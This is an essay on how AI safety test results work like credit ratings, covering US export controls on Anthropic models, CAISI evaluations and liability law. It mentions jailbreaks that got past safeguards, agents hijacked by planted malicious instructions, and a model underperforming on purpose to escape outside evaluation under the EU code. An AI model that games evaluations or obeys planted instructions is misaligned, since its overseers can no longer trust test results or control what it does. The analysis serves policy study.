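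Partnoy calls this reliance "sticky". After 40 years, so many contracts and policies refer to ratings that it is costly for any one investor to change. That probably explains much of it, but CalPERS can afford plenty of analysts, and its choice could also mean that large investors find ratings useful. The reforms don't seem to have made ratings better. Partnoy cites a study which found that after Dodd-Frank the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and that their downgrades were less informative to investors.

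The old problem has since reappeared among life insurers. State regulators still use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer needs, and insurers have been buying more private loans. Many of these loans have private ratings, which outsiders can't check. A 2026 study from Columbia University put such holdings at about $481 billion, or 12% of insurers' rated credit investments, Private Equity Wire reported. Colm Kelleher, chair of the bank UBS, has accused insurers of ratings shopping and called it a "looming systemic risk", according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025).

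The best-known evidence for inflated private ratings is also disputed. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, compared its own staff's ratings of 109 securities with the private ratings they later received. The private ratings were three notches higher on average, The Royal Gazette reported. In 17 cases the difference moved a security from junk to investment grade, according to The DESK's *Ratings agencies spar in private ratings legitimacy debacle*, and the gaps were larger at the smaller agencies. The NAIC retracted its report after the industry objected. KBRA, a newer agency that sells private ratings, emphasizes the retraction. The retraction doesn't show that the ratings were sound, but 109 securities were never a strong basis for judging the whole market.

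The NAIC has been able to challenge private ratings since January 2026, according to Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*. The SEC still decides whose ratings count for regulatory purposes, and in August 2026 it declined to register the agency Egan-Jones for two more classes of securities. The agency's chief executive said in a company statement that it had sought "the two additional licenses" because clients asked for them (Egan-Jones, 2026), wording that fits Partnoy's argument that rating agencies sell regulatory licenses.

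### How far the comparison with AI testing goes

AI testing seems to have fewer conflicts of interest over payment than credit rating, since METR refuses developers' money and governments fund UK AISI and CAISI. That could change if more testers charge for their work, as Apollo Research thinks they should. But developers can also shop for a good review without paying anyone, by giving several groups early access and quoting only the most favorable one.

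Few organisations rate credit or test AI systems. Ten rating agencies had official recognition in early 2017, but Moody's and S&P dominated the market. AI testers are few mainly because expertise is scarce and developers choose who can test their systems. An AI tester would gain what Partnoy calls a regulatory licence only if a rule gave its results legal effect. A short list of approved testers would make that licence more valuable and leave buyers with fewer alternatives if the tests were poor.

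Credit ratings are least like AI test results in how easily they can be checked afterwards. Thousands of bonds come due every year, and each either pays on time or doesn't, so after a decade anyone can count how many AAA borrowers defaulted. Agencies also publish their own records, although these can make them look more accurate than they are. KBRA (2026) reports that more than 99.3% of the securities it first rated AAA kept that rating over one year, but an agency could reach 100% by never changing a rating.

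AI testers have no comparable record. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of whether a tester was right, because even a dangerous model might never cause one. Developers also replace models within months, often before anyone could learn much from their use. Narrower judgements are easier to check. METR's view that Mythos 5 was unlikely to automate research projects lasting several weeks could turn out to be plainly wrong, for instance if people used the model to automate such projects.

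A rater's long record can mislead people when the product being rated changes. The rating agencies had decades of experience with corporate bonds when they began giving mortgage CDOs the same letter grades, and many investors assumed that AAA meant the same thing for both. AI testers face this problem with almost every release, because a new model can do things that the models they tested earlier could not.

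## How AI test results enter government decisions

American regulators wrote credit ratings into law over several decades, and governments are at a much earlier stage with AI test results. Often an official just considers a result alongside other information. A government may also impose or lift a restriction because of a result. The strongest use is a written rule that gives a result legal consequences, as the 1936 ban on speculative bonds did for ratings. In 2026 the US government restricted and then released several models after tests, with almost no published rules. The European Union and some American states have written rules, but these give tests fairly modest legal effects so far.

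### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

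Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The classified tests sort models by how dangerous they might be, and the order sets no pass mark for release. A model below the threshold is not covered, but that does not mean it has been cleared. On paper, a test result helps officials decide which models to look at more closely.

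Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This rules out only powers that someone might read into that section. The order elsewhere preserves whatever authority other laws give each department, and the Commerce Department used one of those laws ten days later.

### The controls on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity partners. The Miami Herald, citing an anonymous person close to Anthropic, reported that the government had tested Fable 5 before the release and approved its deployment, an approval that would have lasted three days. No published government document confirms this account.

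Officials then learned of the report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence. In his letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. A former legal adviser to the State Department called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026).

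Amazon's red-teaming showed that one technique could get past the safeguards, but without a comparison to other models it could not show that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. Anthropic later made that comparison, and several weaker models, including one of OpenAI's, found the same flaws. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also called it odd that the abilities in the Amazon report were not cutting-edge.

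Officials may have had a better reason than the finding itself. According to CyberScoop, they feared that more serious jailbreaks would soon follow and release the abilities Anthropic had described as dangerous. That worry is sensible, because a minor bypass is some evidence that a major one exists. But because the letter gave no reasons, outsiders can't tell how much the officials inferred from Amazon's report. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Fortune, 2026).

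The government lifted the restrictions in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fortune reported the next day that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, after Anthropic trained its new classifier and CAISI researchers tested it.

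Those tests probably helped end the restriction, but the main public account of what CAISI's researchers concluded is a sentence from Anthropic itself. Secretary Lutnick described the outcome more strongly, writing in an X post quoted by CyberScoop that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

### GPT-5.6 and the "green light"

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Its source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

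The same source said that Lutnick wanted all the relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved the model. A release therefore seemed to require several departments to agree, a much higher bar than the one for stopping Fable 5, since a single department could halt a model by letter. In July the head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the controls on Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global (2026)).

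OpenAI began the limited launch on 26 June. Accounts differ on whether the government had to approve the partners or was only told who they were. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) said the government had to approve each customer, with around 20 at launch. OpenAI disliked the arrangement and wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

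CAISI did more testing over the next two weeks, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it had received a green light from government leadership.

A White House official told Axios that no government permission is "required or granted" for AI releases and that decisions about them "rest entirely with the companies" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official said any tests or meetings with government experts were voluntary. But a week earlier, Lutnick had said publicly that the government had approved Fable 5.

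### Whether this is licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner concedes that no single step created such a system. He argues that the steps together did, because the government was now deciding what standards the most advanced models must meet, who could have them early and when the public could have them. On this view, the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI received its "request" less than two weeks after Anthropic lost its two best products in an afternoon.

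The charge also comes from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary preapproval regime in practice and said events had proved this correct. There is also some evidence of what happens when a company declines a voluntary request. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market. Compulsory controls followed. According to Fox Business, the administration instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. Another developer could draw much the same lesson from either account.

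The government's position is stronger in law. The order creates no licence, and an analysis in Just Security argues that it could not have, because the courts would quickly have blocked a permitting scheme with no statute behind it. OpenAI could apparently have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone in June without breaking the order, but it might then have received a letter like Anthropic's, under an export-control law that Congress passed in 2018.

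"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of how these two launches worked. Two leading developers kept their best models from the general public until officials were satisfied, and in September they also kept new models from UK AISI for several weeks at the White House's request. It is harder to say whether the description still fits, because the government has not published its current process. A proper licensing system would also have a public standard, written reasons and a way to appeal. This process delayed products as a licence requirement would, but buyers learned almost nothing about the products from it.

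### What a release after secret tests shows

Officials finalized the voluntary AI safety tests at the start of August. The tests measure hacking ability, but a White House official gave no immediate details about the metrics or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Only participating companies would see the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration declined to hand over key documents in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

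Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tasks, developers could train their models on them and the scores would mean less. But it could explain the framework without revealing the tasks. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

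A reader who learns that a model was released after government testing can infer that officials had a chance to object and did not stop it. How reassuring this is depends on how often they would stop a dangerous model. Suppose again that a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability, and that officials wrongly hold back 5% of harmless models. If they stop nine dangerous models in ten, the chance that a released model has the capability is about 2.6%. It is about 19% if they stop only one in ten. The public cannot tell which figure is closer, because it does not know what the tests were or how many models officials have held back.

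The order's tests also cover only hacking, so a model's release after testing is not evidence about its biological weapons risk or whether it will deceive its users. Even for hacking, officials may have allowed the release of a dangerous model because they trusted its safeguards.

The White House's denial makes the inference weaker still. If no permission is "required or granted", a release reflects only the company's judgement. A salesperson who accepts that denial can't also tell a customer that the government cleared the product. Fable 5 should make buyers cautious too. According to the Miami Herald, the government had tested and approved it before 9 June, but by the evening of 12 June had found it too risky for any foreigner to use.

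### DeepSeek and Kimi K3

People can also read too much into a bad result. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In a simulated environment, agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

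A company planning to let a DeepSeek agent read its email should take the second result seriously. Lutnick drew a far broader conclusion in the news release: "It shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." CAISI had tested one company's models, and none from France, Canada, South Korea or other Chinese developers. The danger also depends on the use. A firm that runs DeepSeek on its own computers to sort invoices has little to fear from jailbreaks, because its staff are unlikely to ask for malware.

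CAISI also overstated one finding in its own summary, where it wrote that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. Its evidence was that one American model cost 35% less, on average, than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. As with the university press releases, part of the exaggeration was in the announcement before any journalist saw it.

The evaluation had a political purpose, since the president's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study Chinese models. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but readers who see only Chinese models tested this way, and only American officials explaining the results, should be careful about comparing the two countries' models in general.

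The 2026 assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was much more careful. UK AISI and CAISI called their tests preliminary and said that the model's hosting had limited which tests they could run. They gave Kimi K3's overall hacking score a wider margin of error than the other models' scores because it came from a single benchmark. They also explained that they had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores did not describe the products the public uses.

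In none of that benchmark's 41 tasks did Kimi K3 reach the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it in about 20. By the rule of three, Kimi K3's result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks. In a second test, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The two most capable models did so in six and seven of ten.

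The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. They added that their test network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a path through it. An official could call Kimi K3 harmless or a menace only by ignoring part of the announcement. The announcement also quoted no politician, which surely helped prevent such misreadings.

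This assessment also bears on a June report that the administration had silenced CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* story, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the new order. Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, and the Center for AI Safety newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* made the same claim. Both relayed press reports, so they add little independent support.

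The centre published the Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July, about six weeks after the story, and updated it in August, so any pause was either short or partial. It may have applied only to American models, since CAISI does not appear to have published its tests of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, but one later assessment is not enough to settle that. If it did, Americans can read the government's findings about a Chinese model they may never use, but not about the American models they use every day.

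### The European code

The European Union's AI Act gives test results a formal role in regulation. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce any "systemic risks" they find. Article 55 lets developers rely on an approved code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until formal standards exist. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

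Under the code's chapter on safety and security, developers must normally test a model themselves and have independent outside evaluators test it too. They can skip the outside evaluators for a particular risk if the model counts as a "similarly safe or safer model". To qualify, it must score at most negligibly higher than a reference model on what the code calls "light-weight benchmarks" of the relevant abilities. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would increase the risk.

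Here, a low score on a quick benchmark can remove the legal duty to commission a slower test. This is a sensible way to save effort on a small model that is plainly weaker than last year's flagship, and a new flagship will rarely qualify because it will usually score higher than the old one. But the exemption depends on the quick test alone, so a model that performs poorly on purpose, or that its developer has prompted badly, could qualify when it shouldn't. The outside evaluators who might have noticed would then never examine it.

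The reference model can be either one that has been through the code's full risk assessment or one that was already on the market when the code appeared. An older model may therefore serve as the standard for safety without having had an outside evaluation. However, the code requires the developer to know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

A second exception applies when a developer has looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. Because good testers are scarce, this exception could apply more often than its drafters intended. A developer that relies on it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment, but still makes that judgement itself.

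The developer also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using risk levels it has defined itself, and must not release the model if the risk is unacceptable. The European AI Office receives a report on all this but issues no certificate. The code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so a company would be wrong to call its model "EU-approved" because it signed the code.

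### State laws that reward testing

Some American states let companies use testing as a legal defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as building an AI system to encourage self-harm. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The law also protects a company that finds the violation in an internal review, if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework.

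Under the Texas clause, a test result has legal value only if the company discovers a violation. This is nearly the reverse of a credit rating, where a good result is the valuable one, and it gives companies a reason to look hard for problems. Its weakness is that it does not require companies to fix what they find, although a separate part of the Act gives them 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them.

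Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, was stricter on this point. It offered a defence to a company that "discovers and cures" a violation as a result of red-teaming, user feedback or internal review, and that otherwise follows NIST's framework or an equivalent. Legislators postponed the Act before it took effect, so it gave no early evidence of how such a defence works.

Both states gave NIST's framework a role that NIST does not claim for it. NIST wrote it as voluntary guidance on managing risk, with no pass mark, and nobody checks who follows it. A company can follow the guidance carefully and still sell a harmful product. But once the guidance counts as part of a defence, companies have a reason to pay consultants to state in writing that they comply, whether or not this makes anything safer. This is a mild form of the regulatory licence that Partnoy described.

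A 2025 Utah law on mental-health chatbots sets something closer to a pass mark. A supplier gains a defence against some claims if it files and follows a written policy that includes testing before release and regularly afterwards. The tests must ensure that the chatbot's answers pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. People can understand this standard, but there is no agreed way to measure it, and the supplier runs the tests.

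A Californian bill, SB 813, came closer still to the credit-rating system. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have used a certificate as a defence when sued over injuries or property damage. They would have been buying legal protection along with an opinion about safety, and if several approved bodies had competed for their business, they could have chosen the most lenient one.

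## Whether a disclaimer protects the tester or the reader in court

The Californian bill would have given developers a defence in lawsuits. Someone who has lost money or been hurt may also want to sue the tester whose result helped to sell the product, and the tester will usually cite its disclaimer.

A court has to decide whether the tester owed this particular reader a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them. Even if the tester did and was careless, the reader usually has to show that relying on the result was reasonable. A disclaimer can affect both questions, because it may show that the tester never took on any responsibility to readers, or that a sensible reader would have looked for better evidence.

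### Thirteen councils and a AAA rating

Between November 2006 and June 2007, 13 local councils in New South Wales bought about A$16 million of notes that S&P had rated AAA. They got back less than 10% of their money. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd* (Jagot, 2012), Australia's Federal Court ordered S&P to pay a third of the councils' losses. The bank ABN Amro, which had created the notes, and the firm that sold them to the councils had to pay a third each.

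The notes were a complicated bet on the price of insuring companies' debts against default, and they exposed investors to 15 times the amount they had put in. To earn a AAA rating, the notes had to fail in fewer than 0.728% of computer simulations. ABN Amro told S&P that the volatility of these insurance prices had averaged 15%, when the true figure was about 28%. S&P could easily have checked, but didn't. Low prices were also bad for the notes, and S&P assumed they would last only one year. If it had assumed two years, the notes would have missed the AAA.

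S&P had realised that 15% was too low by the time it rated the notes that the councils bought. It still rated them AAA, without running any simulations, because it treated them as a copy of an earlier issue. One of its senior analysts wrote that the ratings "had nothing to do with the model!"

S&P had no contract with the councils, and it had warned investors in its disclaimers not to base their decisions on its ratings. The judge, Jayne Jagot, still found that S&P owed the councils a duty of care, because ABN Amro had paid for the rating to show it to investors, and S&P knew that investors would rely on it. The councils could not work out the risk for themselves. According to CLMR's *Federal Court Ruling a Landmark Decision Against Credit Ratings Agency*, Jagot thought it would have been "extraordinary" if the councils had not relied on the rating and on their adviser.

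De Bruyne (2016) explains in *Liability of credit rating agencies* why the disclaimers failed. Issuers pay for ratings because investors use them, so S&P could hardly sell a rating for that purpose and then tell investors to ignore it. A disclaimer could make clear that S&P was not advising any particular council to buy the notes, but it could not excuse S&P from taking care over the rating. The court also thought a disclaimer meant to exclude liability should have been far more prominent.

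S&P appealed. It now accepted that the rating was flawed but argued that it owed investors no duty because it published tens of thousands of opinions that almost anyone could read. The appeal court rejected this argument in 2014 because S&P knew that the issue was worth A$40 million and that each investor had to buy at least A$500,000, so there could be no more than 80 investors (Clarke and Edwards, 2014, *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*). The court also held that any rating implies that the agency had reasonable grounds for it, and that S&P's disclaimer did not cover this implied claim, according to Mondaq's *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia*.

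These facts were unusually bad for S&P. The court did not treat a AAA rating as a guarantee, so an agency that had rated the notes carefully would probably have won even though they failed. Clarke and Edwards, lawyers at an international firm, doubt that English judges would go as far as the Australian ones. They argue that the decision could reward investors who don't try to assess a risk themselves. That is a fair worry about banks and large funds, but less so about a small council sold something its own advisers did not understand.

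### Who may rely on an audit

English courts take a narrower view of who may rely on a professional's report. In 1984 Caparo Industries bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then took over the company. Caparo sued the auditors, Touche Ross, saying it had relied on accounts that showed a profit of about £1.3 million when Fidelity had lost more than £400,000.

In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against Caparo, an investor that had sued the auditor Touche Ross over a company's accounts. Touche Ross did not need a disclaimer to win. It was foreseeable that investors would read the accounts, but the judges held that this was not enough to create a duty to them. The law required an audit to help shareholders as a group supervise the company's directors, not to help investors decide whether to buy shares. To owe Caparo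 a duty, the auditors would have had to know that their report would reach Caparo, or a definite group it belonged to, for a particular kind of transaction, and that Caparo would very probably rely on it.

The Australian decision fits this rule better than it first seems to. CLMR notes that Jagot distinguished the councils' case from another Australian case, much like Caparo's, because S&P had produced its rating specifically for potential investors to rely on.

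English courts have upheld some disclaimers and rejected others. In 1963 the House of Lords dismissed a claim by Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency that had lost about £17,000 after a bank gave a favourable reference for one of the agency's clients. The bank had charged nothing and given the reference "without responsibility". In 1989 the same court ruled for a house buyer, Mrs Smith, after a surveyor missed an unsupported chimney that later collapsed. The surveyor's report also carried a disclaimer, but Smith had paid for the survey through her mortgage lender, and most buyers of modest houses relied on such surveys because a second one was expensive. By then a statute also allowed judges to strike out unreasonable disclaimers.

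### Ratings as protected opinion

American testers can also invoke the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Rating agencies have argued, sometimes successfully, that their ratings are opinions, like newspaper editorials. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled against the software company Compuware in its suit against Moody's, finding that a credit rating communicated no fact that could be proved false.

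The agencies did less well in *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co* (Scheindlin, 2009). Two investors had lost money on highly rated notes from an investment vehicle that held mortgage securities, and they accused Moody's and S&P of fraud. The agencies asked Judge Shira Scheindlin to dismiss the case before trial.

Crowell & Moring's *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings* (2009) summarises the ruling. An agency is normally liable for a rating published to the world only if it knew the rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was, because such ratings are a matter of public concern. The ratings in this case had gone only to a select group of investors, in sales documents the agencies had approved, so they did not have the same protection. De Bruyne adds that an opinion can be misleading if the person giving it doesn't genuinely or reasonably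 believe it. The agencies' standard disclaimers did not protect them from that charge.

Scheindlin let the fraud claims continue but dismissed the other claims against the agencies, including negligence. The investors settled with both agencies in April 2013, according to The National's *ADCB ends Moody's contract* (2013), so no trial established whether the agencies had believed their ratings. The ruling is good authority that a disclaimer does not automatically end a fraud case, but it doesn't show that investors would win at trial.

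### Seals and certificates on products

In March 1966 a Californian, Zayda Hanberry, bought a pair of shoes, slipped on her kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. She said she had bought them because they carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine. The magazine told readers, "We satisfy ourselves that products advertised in Good Housekeeping are good ones". Hanberry claimed its publisher, Hearst, had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

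In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (Ault, 1969), a California appeal court ruled that Hearst could owe Hanberry a duty of care because it had earned money by lending its reputation to the shoes, and the whole purpose of its seal was to persuade people to buy them. Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was merely an opinion. The court rejected this because Hearst had presented itself as an independent expert. The seal promised only a replacement or a refund, but the court held that this could not limit Hearst's liability to someone injured through its negligence.

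The court was deciding only whether Hanberry's claim could go ahead, so it did not find that the shoes were dangerous or that Hearst had been careless. It also refused to hold Hearst responsible for every defective pair, since nobody would think the magazine had tested each one. At most, the seal implied that Hearst had examined samples and found the design and materials satisfactory.

Later courts in California have kept the Hanberry rule narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal held that a magazine was not liable for merely printing an advertisement for a product it had not endorsed. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, a shopper in a later case about chicken certified as humanely raised could not use the rule because she had suffered no physical injury. To win, people who have lost only money must belong to the limited group for whom the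 certifier provided the information, which is close to the English rule on audits.

A certifier with an official role can escape liability too. In 2008 Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which had filled them with cheap industrial silicone. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had audited PIP's quality system, which PIP needed before it could sell implants in the European Union. PIP went bankrupt, so Schmitt sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown TÜV that the company was not using approved silicone.

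In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine implants or read the business records of their manufacturer, PIP. TÜV did have to act if it saw evidence that the implants might not meet the rules. The court agreed that a certifier's work was meant to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients could claim compensation.

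Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year, though in 2020 it accepted in another case that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients. A French court had already found TÜV liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. After several appeals, a Paris court again found TÜV negligent in 2021. A patient's chance of compensation for the same failed certification therefore depended partly on whether she sued in Germany or France.

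### Companies that quote a favourable test

Sometimes the tester sues. In 1983 *Consumer Reports*, the magazine of the nonprofit Consumers Union, praised a lightweight vacuum cleaner made by Regina, a subsidiary of General Signal. Regina quoted the praise in television commercials, although Consumers Union forbids the use of its ratings in advertising. Consumers Union sued for copyright infringement and for falsely suggesting that it endorsed the product.

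In *Consumers Union v General Signal*, a trial judge temporarily barred Regina from running commercials that quoted *Consumer Reports*, but a federal appeals court lifted the order. The appeals court found that using 29 words from an article of about 2,100 was probably fair use. It also found the commercials unlikely to mislead viewers, partly because they stated that *Consumer Reports* was not affiliated with Regina and did not endorse products. In this case the disclaimer protected the advertiser, and the tester had to tolerate a use of its work that it had expressly forbidden.

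In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its face recognition software was among the most accurate on the market and had "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC pointed to tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which the error rates of IntelliVision's algorithms varied with people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision settled, paid no fine, and agreed not to make such claims unless competent testing supported them.

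Regulators and courts judge an advertisement by the overall impression it gives its intended audience, even if every sentence is true. In one American scheme, companies posted cheques for about $3.50 to small businesses. They disclosed in small print on the back that anyone who cashed the cheque was signing up for a monthly internet service. More than 200,000 businesses and individuals paid for the service, but fewer than 1% ever used it. In 2006 a federal appeals court found the scheme deceptive despite the small print.

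Australian judges take a similar approach. The supermarket chain Coles advertised bread as "Baked Today, Sold Today" when a supplier had partly baked and frozen it elsewhere and Coles had only finished baking it in the shop. The court found this misleading and later imposed a A$2.5 million penalty, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest*.

The FTC's guidance on endorsements defines an endorsement as any advertising message that consumers are likely to think reflects the opinions or findings of someone other than the advertiser. A company can therefore create an endorsement by quoting a tester who never meant to give one. The company need not use the tester's exact words, but it must not take them out of context or reword them so as to distort the tester's opinion.

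A more recent AI case shows how a narrow result can become a false general claim. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when independent testing on general text had found 53% accuracy. The FTC said the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing. Even a 98% score on student essays would not have supported an advertisement about blog posts. Workado also settled.

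The FTC may now be more reluctant to bring AI cases. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. But that order concerned a tool that could write fake reviews, so the decision is weak evidence of how the FTC would treat false claims of accuracy.

### AI testers

No court appears to have decided whether an AI evaluator is liable to someone who relied on its report. Applying these cases to AI therefore means arguing by analogy, and a judge could disagree with any part of the argument.

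Suppose a company loses money after relying on METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and sues METR. METR published the report for everyone, took no payment for it and did not write it to help anyone choose a product. An English court would probably reject the claim before considering METR's disclaimers. An Australian court probably would too, because METR had no equivalent of S&P's 80 investors. In the United States, free speech would be a strong defence for a public report on a matter of public concern. Putting the warning about oversight in a footnote therefore probably makes little difference to METR's legal position, though it matters a good deal to readers.

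A paid tester could be in a much weaker position. Suppose a developer pays a testing firm for a report on a medical chatbot and sends the report to 20 hospitals, as the firm knows it will. If the firm copied the developer's error rate without checking it, the case would look a lot like the Australian one, and the words "this is not an endorsement" would probably not protect the firm. The firm might still argue that a hospital, unlike a small council, has the expertise to run its own trial. CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* makes the same point about sophisticated investors.

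The wording of the firm's disclaimer would also matter. If the report plainly stated that nobody had tested the chatbot on children, a hospital that used it on children could hardly complain that the firm had missed a problem there. A specific statement of what the tester left out limits what a reader can reasonably conclude from the report. A general denial of responsibility protects the firm less, because to accept it a court would have to ignore the purpose for which the firm sold its work.

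If the chatbot injured a patient, the Californian rule on seals might help the patient, but only if the tester had lent its name to the product and the patient had relied on that. Most patients will never have heard of the tester and would have a more obvious claim against the hospital or the developer.

Government testers have different protection. In 1961 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by a couple who had overpaid for a house after a federal agency inspected it carelessly and valued it too highly. The claim failed because the law that lets people sue the federal government excludes claims based on misrepresentation, even careless misrepresentation. A buyer who relied on a careless CAISI report would probably lose for the same reason, whatever the wording of its disclaimer. UK AISI has no such blanket immunity, and the English statute on unreasonable disclaimers covers government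 departments too. But a buyer would first have to show that the institute owed it a duty, which would be hard for a report addressed to the general public.

### Developers that quote them

A developer that quotes a tester faces more legal risk than the tester does, because advertising law does not depend on a duty of care to each reader. For example, Anthropic stated that CAISI researchers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". No public evidence shows that this was false. If the FTC examined such a statement, it would want evidence that the researchers held that opinion, and it would consider whether customers took the statement to mean that the US government had approved the product.

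The caveats in the rest of Anthropic's post would help the company, but a salesperson who copied only the praise onto a slide would create a greater legal risk. OpenAI's more careful summary of METR's work on Sol looks safer.

Business customers may find it hard to sue over such a quotation. Many software contracts have a clause in which the buyer agrees it has not relied on any statement outside the contract. Courts often enforce these clauses between companies, at least where there was no fraud. As a result, a regulator could treat a quotation as deceptive, and the company that bought the model because of it could still recover nothing.

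## Ways to keep a test result from passing as approval

A court can sometimes compensate a buyer who relied on a misleading result, but only after the buyer has been harmed. Testers, developers and regulators can act earlier, as the result passes from the report to the buyer. Few have tried this with AI, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

### Rules on quotation

The simplest remedy is to limit what a company may say about a test, because exaggeration often starts in the developer's own announcement.

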